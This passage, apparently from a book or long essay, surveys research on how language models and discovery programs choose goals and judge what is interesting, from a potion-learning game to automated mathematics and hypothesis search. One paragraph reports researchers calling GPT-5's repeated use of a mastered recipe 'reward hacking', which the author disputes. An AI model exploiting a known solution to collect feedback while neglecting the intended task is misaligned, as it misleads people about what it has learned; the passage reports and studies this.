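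Most people tried to learn all six. In the original study, Molinaro and colleagues found that ordinary learning progress explained their choices poorly. Someone working through the 12 possible recipes for a potion has a success rate of zero until the right one turns up, so by that measure they are getting nowhere. But each failure rules out a sequence. The researchers therefore measured how much of the search remained:

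$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{different sequences tried}}{\text{possible sequences}},$$

with $L$ dropping to 0 once the player finds the recipe. After nine different failures on a two-ingredient potion, $L$ is 0.25, although the success rate hasn't moved. Of the statistical models they compared, the one combining $L$ with the success rate described people's choices best. On average, people favoured potions that they had not mastered but were close to working out.

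### One recipe, many times

Molinaro and colleagues ran each language model 50 times on a text version of the game. Every prompt included a record of the earlier attempts, so the models did not have to remember them. Four were general-purpose models. The fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments to imitate their participants.

The researchers used entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, to measure how widely a player spread their choices, where $p_i$ is the share of choices that went to potion $i$. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often. The table gives averages.

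| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 68% | 7% | 26% |
| Correct in test, familiar potions | 64% | 99% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Correct in test, new potions | 15% | 9% | 4% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 88% | 62% | 63% |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | 53% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 35% |
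| Entropy of choices | 1.67 | 1.51 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.41 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 scored higher than people while learning but far lower in the test, because they had learned so little. In GPT-5's median run, all 144 free attempts succeeded, presumably because it had found a recipe during practice and kept using it. Its median test score was 17 per cent, or one in six, which is what a player who knows only one recipe would get.

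Molinaro and colleagues interpret this as "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited a known solution for positive feedback even though nobody had offered them an incentive. The term is a little unfair, since it implies that the models were supposed to do something else. The prompt described a game about creating potions and did not include learning as an aim, so filling the same flask repeatedly is a defensible way to play. People could have played that way too, but the original study identified a group of only eight participants out of 175 who stuck to a few potions they had mastered. Their accuracy fell from 67 per cent while learning to 46 per cent in the test, a much smaller drop than GPT-5's.

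Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but without learning to make it. In all 50 runs it favoured the first potion on the list, and in the median run it never filled the flask during the 144 free attempts. The researchers doubt that garbled answers explain this, because its responses were valid and it did much better when they turned the game into one about acrobatics. Overall, it chose two-ingredient potions almost exactly as often as people did, but apparently by coincidence. The first potion on the list takes two ingredients in some versions of the game and four in others, so Claude chose two-ingredient potions nearly all the time in some runs and hardly ever in the rest.

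Position in the list had weaker effects on the other models. Centaur tended to choose from the top and Qwen3 from the bottom, while GPT-5 favoured neither overall. Centaur also switched potions more often than people did and learned little, despite its training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it sometimes cycled through all six in a regular order, as people did to rehearse recipes they had found. But its runs were too alike. Its test scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people's. Replacing the students with 50 copies of Gemini would therefore not capture those who got confused or bored.

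### Attempts to make the models more human

GPT-5 had played with its reasoning set to the minimum. Molinaro and colleagues also asked three of the models, including GPT-5, to reason step by step before each choice. GPT-5's accuracy while learning rose to 99 per cent, but it still picked the same potion as last time in 98 per cent of attempts and scored only 32 per cent in the test. Gemini now made every familiar potion correctly in every test. The researchers' summary was that reasoning had "little impact", but Qwen3 changed more than that suggests. It repeated potions 69 per cent of the time instead of 94 and doubled its test score to 38 per cent, which is still well below people's.

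Telling GPT-5 to respond as an undergraduate taking part in a study for course credit made little difference. The same instruction made Gemini less like the students in one respect, because it cycled through the potions about ten times per run, compared with twice for people.

The researchers also replaced potions and ingredients with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket". The overall pattern stayed the same, and GPT-5 still repeated one goal almost every time, so its narrowness doesn't seem to come from anything it had read about potions. According to the argument from borrowing, a model should go wrong where human text gives it no guidance. The subject matter of the invented-word version has much less precedent in human text, yet GPT-5 did no worse on it than on the potion version.

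Most of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers tried one later model, GPT-5.4, which played a copy of the students' online game through a web browser and was allowed more reasoning. It tended to repeat the same potion with the same ingredients whether or not the attempt had worked, and it scored 27 per cent while learning and 18 per cent in the test. So matching the students' conditions more closely didn't make the model more like people. But using a browser adds difficulties, and a model that misreads the screen may seem to have odd preferences.

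Choosing among six potions is also a narrow test of goal selection, since people usually have to come up with their own goals. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-4o to invent tasks. GPT-4o's tasks were less social, less physical and more abstract, even when the researchers told it about the values and thinking styles that influence people's choices. Yet they came across as more fun and more novel.

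### Rating mathematics problems

Judging tasks is closer than playing a game to the way OMNI uses a language model. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models' judgments of mathematics problems with those of two groups of people. The first group was 63 people recruited online, all with some college mathematics. They spent at least a minute on each problem and rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Their problems were taken or adapted from American school competitions. The second group was 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, who judged past Olympiad problems and said which qualities make a problem interesting.

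For the online group, the researchers compared each problem's average human rating with its average rating from a model. The squared correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. When they compared two random halves of the human group, they got 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would have.

That result is impressive, but it rests on only 18 problems. One of them, "What is 28 + 13?", was there to catch careless raters. If the correlation included it, agreement that this sum is dull could have raised the figure considerably.

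An average also hides how much people disagree. Suppose five people rate a problem 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, while a model gives it 50 five times. The averages match, but the model's ratings don't show that some people like the problem and others dislike it. Mishra and colleagues measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average change in points needed to turn one set of ratings into the other. In the example that is (40 + 20 + 0 + 20 + 40) / 5 = 24 points. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart on average. The models were 12.4 to 21.9 points from the people, with GPT-5 at 21.2.

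It is not obvious that a single model should reproduce the spread of a crowd's ratings, since one person who rated the same problem 20 times would presumably give similar answers too. The mismatch matters when someone uses the model in place of a group, or assumes that a problem the model rates as dull is dull to everyone.

Mistral 7B, a small model that a strong mathematician would not otherwise choose, came closest to the spread of human ratings. Lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into its answers, increased its distance from people from 12.4 to 19.0. Much of its apparent diversity therefore came from random sampling, which doesn't reproduce the differences in taste usually found among people who disagree about a problem.

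The reasons behind the ratings also matched poorly. The Olympiad competitors rated how important various qualities were, such as a simple and elegant problem statement, and together used the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models picked only one or two points on the scale for each quality, even over 50 attempts. This is partly the problem of spread again. A more distinctive difference is that the models tied interest more closely to difficulty. Within one person's ratings, the two had an average squared correlation of 0.47, while for most models it was above 0.8. Part of the gap may be noise, since each person rated a problem only once, but it suggests that the models' interest ratings depended largely on how hard a problem looked. A model that rates this way could agree with people about competition problems and still choose badly where the hard problems are tedious.

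Mishra and colleagues also had three of the models write new competition problems, and they discarded the invalid ones. A new group of people rated the rest as moderately interesting, averaging about 60 out of 100 for each model. But the language models were much worse at predicting these ratings. The best of them reached a correlation of only 0.34, or about 0.11 when squared, and how well a model judged human-written problems didn't predict how well it judged the new ones.

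This comes closest in either study to testing borrowed relevance away from its sources, because the new problems differed systematically from human-written ones. The result fits the argument from borrowing, but the evidence is weak. There were few problems, and the most and least popular in the sample averaged about 83 and 44, so it included no very dull problems that would have made agreement easy. The result may also reflect problems that were simply hard to rank, rather than unfamiliar.

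### Why more judges may not help

If one model is too uniform, an engineer could ask several and combine their answers. Mishra and colleagues tried every combination of their 12 models. The best, which joined three Mistral models with OpenAI's o3, came within 9.1 points of the human ratings, about as close as people are to one another. The distance was similar when they chose the combination on some problems and tested it on others. But GPT-5 and o3 together were 20.6 points away, and adding models to the best combination tended to make it worse.

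*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect little from most combinations of models. The researchers collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and put 100 of them to 25 language models, 50 times each. The 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". To measure similarity, the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers and compared those. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, whereas randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

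The comparison with random pairs exaggerates the effect, as Jiang and colleagues partly acknowledge, because any two metaphors about time resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe. A group of people answering the same requests would have been a better baseline, since many people would surely also say that time is a river. Even so, models from different companies sometimes produce the same phrases word for word, which makes it hard to regard them as independent sources of ideas.

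Lack of independence greatly reduces the value of a panel. If $n$ judges make errors of the same size and every pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them is only as good as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2. (The similarity scores for text are not correlations between errors, so they can't be put straight into the formula.) If the models converge on similar ideas because they learned from similar data, they are likely to overlook the same things as judges, and a panel of them would mostly repeat one opinion. Mishra and colleagues' best combination shows that some panels can imitate the spread of human ratings, but it doesn't show that they would notice a promising problem that each member alone would miss.

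Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that automated ratings tracked the human average less well when people disagreed. Some of that drop is expected, because answers that divide people tend to have middling averages, which leaves less variation to predict. But a second opinion would be most useful for those answers.

### Different from people, but by what standard?

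These studies are evidence against treating a language model as a faithful stand-in for human interest, especially when it replaces a group of people. They bear less directly on OMNI, because its language model judged which tasks would bore another agent, whereas the models in the potion game chose their own goals. GPT-5 spent most of its attempts on a potion it could already make, the kind of task that OMNI's model dismissed as boring. If GPT-5 had been shown another player's record and asked which potions were no longer worth that player's time, it might well have named that one, but Molinaro and colleagues didn't test this. If a model can recognise what people find boring and still choose it, OMNI's approach could work even with a model that plays the potion game badly.

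A model that chooses differently from people doesn't necessarily have its own standard of worth. A standard should pick out the same thing when irrelevant details change. Claude's preference fails this test, since moving a potion to the top of the list was enough to make it the favourite. GPT-5's choices did depend on something relevant to the potion, which was whether the model had the recipe. This is probably because its training rewarded it for completing tasks, in which case the standard came from its designers. The experiment can't confirm that, because the researchers looked only at behaviour and not at what produced it.

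The students had almost nothing to lose in the game either. They could have repeated one potion without penalty, but most chose to learn the others. Varied exploration therefore doesn't require immediate stakes. An enactivist could answer that the students brought habits of learning from lives in which ignorance has harmful consequences, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

Molinaro and colleagues add that matching human goal selection is not always desirable, and that the danger lies in ignoring the differences. They illustrate this with a second game, in which players fill fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish. A net holds only one kind of animal, so switching means emptying it, but the amounts on offer change and switching is often the better choice. People tend to stay with their first choice for too long. GPT-5 showed this tendency more strongly than people did, and Claude never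 switched in 30 of its 40 runs. Gemini showed it about as strongly as people, though it may have been trained on the published data from the original experiment. A model used to pilot a psychology study of stubbornness needs this tendency, but it would be a drawback in a model that decides when a laboratory should give up on a line of research.

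## Programs that choose their own mathematical and scientific questions

A program that can apply rules of inference can produce true statements forever, but nearly all of them will be worthless. For example, after proving that 7 + 5 = 12, it can prove that 7 + 6 = 13. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that rewarding an agent for every new state it reaches works well in a maze but not in mathematics, where only certain new states are interesting. A program that sets its own questions therefore needs some way to judge which new questions are good.

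### AM's hand-written rules

Douglas Lenat wrote a measure of interestingness by hand for AM, the Automated Mathematician of his 1976 Stanford thesis. AM started from simple concepts such as sets and equality and made new ones by altering those it had. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, count 243 heuristics, the rules of thumb that determined what AM tried next and how it rated the results. The program kept a list of possible tasks and worked on the one rated highest.

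One heuristic in Lenat's program AM was to try a weaker test when hardly anything passed the current one. Another was to collect the inputs that give a function extreme results. Suppose the function counts a number's divisors. The number 1 has one divisor, while 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 have two each, so a program looking for numbers with very few divisors will come across the primes without being told about them. AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*). It judged its conjectures by examples and by Lenat's principles, and did not try to prove them.

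AM then stopped producing worthwhile new concepts. Lenat had designed its heuristics for sets and other simple structures. They worked less well for number theory, and AM could not write new ones for the concepts it had created. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a further explanation in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by making small changes to these programs. For example, its test for equal lists checked whether the first elements matched and then did the same for the rest. Deleting the check on the elements leaves a test of whether two lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short Lisp program often yields another sensible mathematical concept. Later concepts had longer definitions, and small changes to those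 mostly produced nonsense.

On this account, some of AM's apparent taste came from its notation. In the same year, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna reported in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* that the thesis's description of the program did not always match the program, which made it hard to tell how much the general heuristics had contributed and how much came from special-purpose code. Both criticisms make AM weak evidence that a short list of rules can capture mathematical interest, as does the fact that Lenat already knew primes were worth finding when he wrote the rules.

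### Conjectures that are hard but provable

Minimo, the system that Poesia and colleagues built, has no rules about which subjects are interesting and learns from no human text. It starts with the axioms of one field, such as arithmetic, and a language model with random weights. The same model writes conjectures and guides the search for proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 200 conjectures. At every point, the program allows only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement, so even an untrained model writes mathematics, though much of it is false.
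2. The program searches for a proof of each conjecture, up to a fixed limit.
3. It measures how difficult each proof was for the current model. It labels the hardest 10 per cent of the conjectures "hard", the easiest half "trivial" and the rest "easy".
4. The model trains on the proofs and the labelled conjectures, so that in the next round the program can request hard ones.

The difficulty of a proof depends on how likely the model was to find it. If the proof takes actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ in states $s_1,\dots,s_m$, the measure is

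$$\log \pi(\text{proof}) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right step. Lower values mean harder proofs. Suppose a proof has three steps, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.1, and its logarithm is about −2.3. If training raises each probability to 0.8, the product becomes 0.51 and the logarithm about −0.7. The conjecture may then no longer count as hard, and the model has to find a harder one.

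At first the program can prove only 10 to 20 per cent of the conjectures, so it also learns from failures. For example, a failed attempt to prove that 2 + 1 = 0 may establish that 2 + 1 = 3, and the program then stores those steps as a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. When Poesia and colleagues turned this feature off, training tended to collapse into easy conjectures.

Minimo ran for five rounds each in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Its conjectures became harder, and it got better at proving conjectures it had not seen. In group theory, the average proof of a new conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Minimo also proved more and more of 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write formal proofs, although it had not trained on either set. The theorems are few and elementary, but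 the results show that a model can learn skills from questions chosen without human examples and use them on human questions.

It does not follow that the questions were good ones. In the last round of group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was that, for every $g$ in a group,

$$\text{if } e = (g^{-1})^2, \text{ then } e^2 = e\big(e\big(e\,(g^{-1})^2\big)\big).$$

Here $e$ is the identity, the element that leaves every other element unchanged when multiplied by it, so both sides of the second equation equal $e$. Padding has made the statement $e = e$ hard, and Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that Minimo most often finds harder conjectures by making statements longer and more complicated.

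They attribute this to Minimo's fixed library. Minimo adds no definitions or lemmas to its axioms, so it has to prove everything from the beginning, whereas mathematicians build up concepts that let them state deep results briefly. A lemma saying that multiplying by $e$ changes nothing would make the padded conjecture easy to prove, so it would no longer count as hard. That would help with this kind of padding, but probably not with the general problem that hard questions can be uninteresting. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers can take many steps even for someone who knows all the rules of arithmetic, and the answer is usually of no interest.

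Difficulty, much like learning progress, is useful for deciding what to practise next, but it is a poor measure of worth. Mishra, Poesia and colleagues recommend that discovery systems treat interest as a separate quality, because people's ratings of difficulty and interest were only loosely linked.

### Searching for the measure itself

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to have a program find a measure of interestingness, rather than writing one themselves or using difficulty as the measure. In their environment, FERMAT, an agent makes new definitions and conjectures by applying rules to those it already has. One rule adds "there exists", which can turn the relation $x \times z = y$ into "there exists a $z$ such that $x \times z = y$", the definition of $x$ dividing $y$. A theorem prover then tries to prove or disprove the agent's conjectures.

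The number of possible concepts grows quickly, so a separate program scores how interesting each one is, and the agent builds on those with high scores. A search method called EvoAbstract evolves these scoring programs. GPT-4o-mini rewrites the more successful programs to make new ones, and periodically extracts useful subroutines that later programs can share.

This search needs its own standard of success, and here Tsoukalas and colleagues turned to human mathematics. For number theory they listed 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, which grew out of training for the United States Olympiad team. For finite fields they made a similar list of 67. An agent receives one point when it produces something on the list, $\mathcal{E}$, and nothing otherwise. The best scoring program is

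$$\mathcal{I}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{I}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\mathcal{E}}(S_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the point for adding a listed item by action $a_t$ in theory $S_t$, and $\gamma$ can reduce the value of later points.

The table gives the average number of listed items that agents found in 60-second runs. The hand-written measure comes from HR, a theory-forming program. Simon Colton, who also made The Painting Fool, developed HR with Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh.

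| How the agent chose what to build on | Starting from basic arithmetic | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| HR's measure favouring concepts made in few steps | 8.6 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote without evolution, average | 6.5 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Evolution without shared subroutines | 22.4 | 10.2 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 24.0 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

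Evolutionary search found much better measures of interestingness than GPT-4o wrote unaided. GPT-4o's programs favoured concepts with long histories and many connections, which often led the agent away from the textbook's contents. The shared subroutines made the winning programs easier to read but did not reliably improve their scores. Starting from basic arithmetic, the agent found powers and primes, but the best method reached only about 13 per cent of the 180 items.

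A measure scores well here if it leads an agent to concepts already in a textbook. An original concept counts only if it helps the agent reach a listed one. This is still better than rewarding resemblance to the target, which failed when used to breed a picture of a skull, because an evolved program can give high scores to stepping stones that are not on the list and look nothing like the concepts that are. Such a measure could in principle be useful beyond the textbook. A good test would be to evolve it on number theory and see whether it leads an agent to worthwhile concepts in another field.

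The evolved measures also had obvious faults. They rated equality so highly that agents produced many redundant or empty statements. Agents that found the primes often did little with them because their libraries already held too many other concepts.

### What mathematicians single out

The textbook list treats everything on it as equally good and everything else as worthless. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, uses finer evidence about which theorems people value. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written by volunteers in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Its contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, put some on curated lists and give names to some. Gangloff asks whether a theorem's measurable features predict these choices.

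The score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a theorem people singled out higher than one they did not, when both come from the same branch of mathematics. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Ranking by | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
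| Longest chain of earlier results beneath it | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features available once the theorem has a proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Those features and the model's rating together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature predicts as well as the full set, which counts against any system that pursues only one. The best predictors include the ratio of proof length to statement length and the depth of the chain of earlier results that the proof rests on. Minimo's padded conjecture scores low on the first because its statement grew along with its proof. But it would be risky for a program to simply maximise this ratio. Mathlib's contributors have already left out most of the provable but worthless theorems, so a feature that distinguishes the better theorems in the library might favour worthless ones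 outside it.

Gangloff expected mathematicians in different branches to value different things, but found no sign of it. Weights learned from all branches together predicted choices at least as well as weights learned separately for each. The weights also transferred partly to two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light. On one list of famous theorems in Metamath's main library, the Mathlib weights scored 0.769, compared with 0.778 for weights learned from that library. These results suggest that mathematicians share a standard that a program can learn, although people who contribute to formal libraries also share much of their education.

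#### Beyond the training data

Gangloff tested whether language models do well here by remembering which theorems are famous. Using 1,418 papers posted after the models' release, he measured how well a model's ratings picked out the results that authors had stated in their introductions. The model did slightly better on these than on older papers, so it was extending a standard to new theorems rather than recalling verdicts on old ones. This is evidence against the strong form of the argument from borrowing, according to which a model should fail where human text contains no verdict. The evidence is limited because the papers still belong to established fields and their authors had already decided that the results deserved a paper.

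Predicting which results other mathematicians would find useful was harder. Among older papers, the model's rating scored 0.591 at picking out results that later papers cited. A prediction based on whether the authors put a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma scored 0.625.

#### New definitions

The methods failed more clearly on definitions. Features available when a definition is written scored 0.609 at predicting which definitions Mathlib's contributors would list as important, and the language model scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. Later use was a better predictor, scoring 0.677. For theorems, later use added nothing to the other features. Gangloff concludes that people value theorems for their content but value definitions for what they make possible, and suggests that an exploring program should keep new definitions provisionally and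 judge them by how they are used.

If this is right, it is a serious problem for a program meant to create new mathematics. Minimo lacks new definitions, which were most of what AM produced. When a definition is new, neither its form nor a model's taste learned from others is much help in judging its value.

The features were also poor at picking out a theorem from close variants of it. For each of 1,467 theorems, a language model wrote dull alternatives, such as special cases and weaker versions. The surrounding text contained clues because its authors had written it with the real theorem in mind. After Gangloff removed such clues, the features ranked the real theorem first in only 33 per cent of groups, compared with 21 per cent expected by chance.

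### Rewarding a change of mind

Outside mathematics, a program can also run experiments and be wrong about their results. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses this to choose scientific hypotheses, by rewarding experiments that change a language model's belief. The system is given a dataset but no research question. A group of language-model agents proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it on the data, and reviews the result.

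Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise partly because scientists disagree so much about which work is interesting that automatically imitating their judgement seemed unreliable. Their design uses human text to set the expectation that a good result departs from, not to judge whether the result is worthwhile.

#### From yes-or-no answers to Bayesian surprise

The program asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it the experiment. With GPT-4o, $n$ was 30. If the model says yes $k$ times, the program represents its belief $\theta$, the probability that the hypothesis holds, by the distribution

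$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k).$$

This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, with its average at $(1+k)/(2+n)$. It becomes narrower as the number of answers grows. The program then shows the model the experimental result and asks another $n$ times. If it now gets $k'$ yeses, it adds both sets of answers together:

$$\theta \mid \text{result} \sim \text{Beta}\big(1+k+k',\ 1+(n-k)+(n-k')\big).$$

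Bayesian surprise is the distance from the first distribution, $p$, to the second, $p'$, which the program measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \int_0^1 p'(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p'(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

It is zero if the result leaves the distribution unchanged and grows as the two distributions move apart. AutoDiscovery bases its reward on whether the model changes its leaning, rather than directly on this number. It gives one point if the average belief reaches or crosses 0.5, and none otherwise. The table shows some cases with $n = 10$.

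| Yes answers before | Yes answers after seeing the result | Average belief | Bayesian surprise | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75 → 0.45 | 2.43 | 1 |
| 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.92 → 0.73 | 1.85 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.92 → 0.55 | 4.71 | 0 |

The largest surprise in the table earns no points and the smallest earns one, because the two sets of answers are added together. If the model initially leans towards yes, its average belief can fall to 0.5 or below only when $k + k' \le n$, so a unanimous yes can be overturned only by a unanimous no. The rule is therefore easiest to satisfy when the model holds a belief weakly, although the classic case of an important scientific surprise is overturning something everyone was sure of.

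Agarwal and colleagues count the earlier answers because the new ones alone can erase a strong belief. GPT-4o's answers on whether health is a strong predictor of lifespan initially averaged 0.96, strongly in favor. After they showed it 25 supporting facts and 25 contradictory ones, its new answers alone averaged 0.51, close to neutral. People don't usually abandon a firm belief so quickly, and often they are right not to. But giving the earlier belief exactly as much weight as the new evidence is a designer's choice, and it affects which findings count as discoveries.

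#### Searching a tree of hypotheses

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. A new hypothesis grows from an earlier one, and the model that proposes it sees all the experiments on the branch above. To decide where to grow the tree, the program gives each candidate branch $H$ the score

$$\text{UCT}(H) = \frac{\text{surprises found in the branch}}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}},$$

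where $N$ counts visits and $C$ sets how strongly the program favours places it has seldom tried. Suppose one branch has produced 3 surprises in 10 visits and another none in 2, their parent has had 12 visits and $C$ is 1. The first branch scores 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00 and the second 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the program tries the second again despite its record. A further rule limits how many new hypotheses can grow from one place until the program has visited it more often. After each experiment, the program updates the scores all the way back to the root.

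Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, allowing 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other ways of searching, and did best on 17 of the datasets. Its advantage over a greedy search, which always pursues the most successful branch, disappeared when they replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o4-mini. They suggest that o4-mini proposed fewer duplicate hypotheses by itself.

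### Is a surprising result an important one?

Surprising a language model is useful only if the same results would surprise people who know the subject. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had people rate hypotheses from four of the datasets, with three raters per hypothesis. They also ran versions of the search that used a model's direct answers about whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful as the reward. Raters could give any score from 0 to 1, and the table shows the averages.

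| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model calling it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model calling it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model calling it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is a striking success for Bayesian surprise. Measuring a change in the model's belief found far more results that surprised people than asking the model for its opinion did. (The rates among raters with low, medium and high familiarity with the dataset were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.62, so the overall 0.67 cannot be a simple average of them.)

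Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, which overstates their expertise. The researchers used the survey platform Prolific to recruit people with a master's degree or doctorate in a broad range of technical fields. The typical participant took 20 minutes to judge 20 hypotheses. An engineer with a doctorate may know little about Alzheimer's disease, the subject of one of the 21 datasets.

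The other two columns, interest and usefulness, hardly vary. People rated results from a search that rewarded surprise as no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues infer that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a discovery system. The raters may also have been generous to any hypothesis that sounded scientific, since they had only a minute to assess each one. Or surprise and importance may be different things. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it doesn't support the idea that pursuing surprise leads to more important results.

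Agarwal and colleagues cite some outside evidence for a link, a 2023 study in which Feng Shi and James Evans found that papers with surprising combinations of contents tended to have more impact. But people had chosen to write those papers, and editors had usually chosen to publish them. Surprise may be a much worse guide among all the hypotheses a program can generate than among projects that somebody already thought worthwhile. The same caution applied to the features of theorems in Mathlib.

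A surprise can also come from poor data. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises occurred when the model expected a relationship that the data did not support. One of the paper's example analyses looks for an interaction between education and brain pathology in 80 donors and finds none, but the software warns that the variables may overlap too much to separate, so the result is weak evidence about whether the interaction exists. Chance can also make false hypotheses appear true. If a program tests 200 false hypotheses at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about ten will appear true, and a model that correctly disbelieved them will be surprised. Rewarding those surprises sends the search back to the same part of the tree, much as the noisy television kept attracting a curious agent.

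Even a genuine surprise may not matter. Suppose a model predicts that taller people save more money, and a sound study of one town finds that they don't. The model has to revise that belief, but almost none of its others. In 1887, by contrast, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to find the difference in the speed of light that they expected from the Earth's motion, and giving up that expectation eventually required changes to much of physics. Bayesian surprise treats each hypothesis separately, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. It would also miss important results that confirm expectations, such as the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, which many physicists had expected to exist.

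A better measure might count how many of a model's other beliefs change when the tested belief changes. This would come closer to measuring importance, but it would still depend on which beliefs the model had learned from people and whether it connected them correctly.

Human judgement enters AutoDiscovery in other ways too. The researchers chose datasets partly for their association with leading publications, and someone had already decided which variables were worth measuring. The instructions to the agent that proposes experiments describe it as "a curious researcher" and call for something "creative and interesting", so the choice of candidates still relies on human taste.

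### Who sets the questions now

The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024 and described in *Nature* in 2026, covers more of the research process. Language models propose ideas in machine learning, run experiments and write papers about them. The system also scores the ideas for qualities such as interestingness and novelty before choosing which to pursue. This resembles OMNI, which Jeff Clune also worked on, but OMNI checks its choices against an agent's measured progress, whereas a model scoring its own untested idea can rely only on its training.

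Amayuelas and colleagues divide science into answering given questions and coming up with good ones, and argue that developers have concentrated on answering. They grant that the AI Scientist and similar systems set their own subgoals, which is a real form of choice. But people supply the frame, which stays fixed while the system works. They want a system to propose its own problem domain, benchmark or measure of success, then revise it based on what it learns. Of the systems they examine, they consider AutoDiscovery the closest to this, because it starts with only a dataset and no research goal.

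FunSearch improved a bound in the cap set problem, AlphaTensor found faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaEvolve improved a bound on how many spheres can touch a central one. Mishra and colleagues observe that all three relied on targets that people had posed or on carefully designed heuristics. More powerful systems have not yet changed this. Gangloff describes two results from 2026. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Claude translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, largely autonomously, in eleven days. In both cases the system pursued a fixed objective within an existing body of concepts and did not have to decide whether the problem was worth solving.

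In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* that people still set its research priorities. This is the company's account of its own practice, and it doesn't establish that a model would choose worse. Even if a model could propose plausible priorities, a laboratory has good reason to let people decide, because a mistaken priority can waste months of work before anyone notices.

The systems themselves lose little by such mistakes. If all 500 of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses turn out to be dull, the researchers have wasted their budget, but the language model is unchanged, as it would be if all 500 were brilliant. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that the results stay in the search tree and do not update the model, so a new search without that tree could count the same findings as surprising again.

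## Language-model agents left without a task for thirty hours

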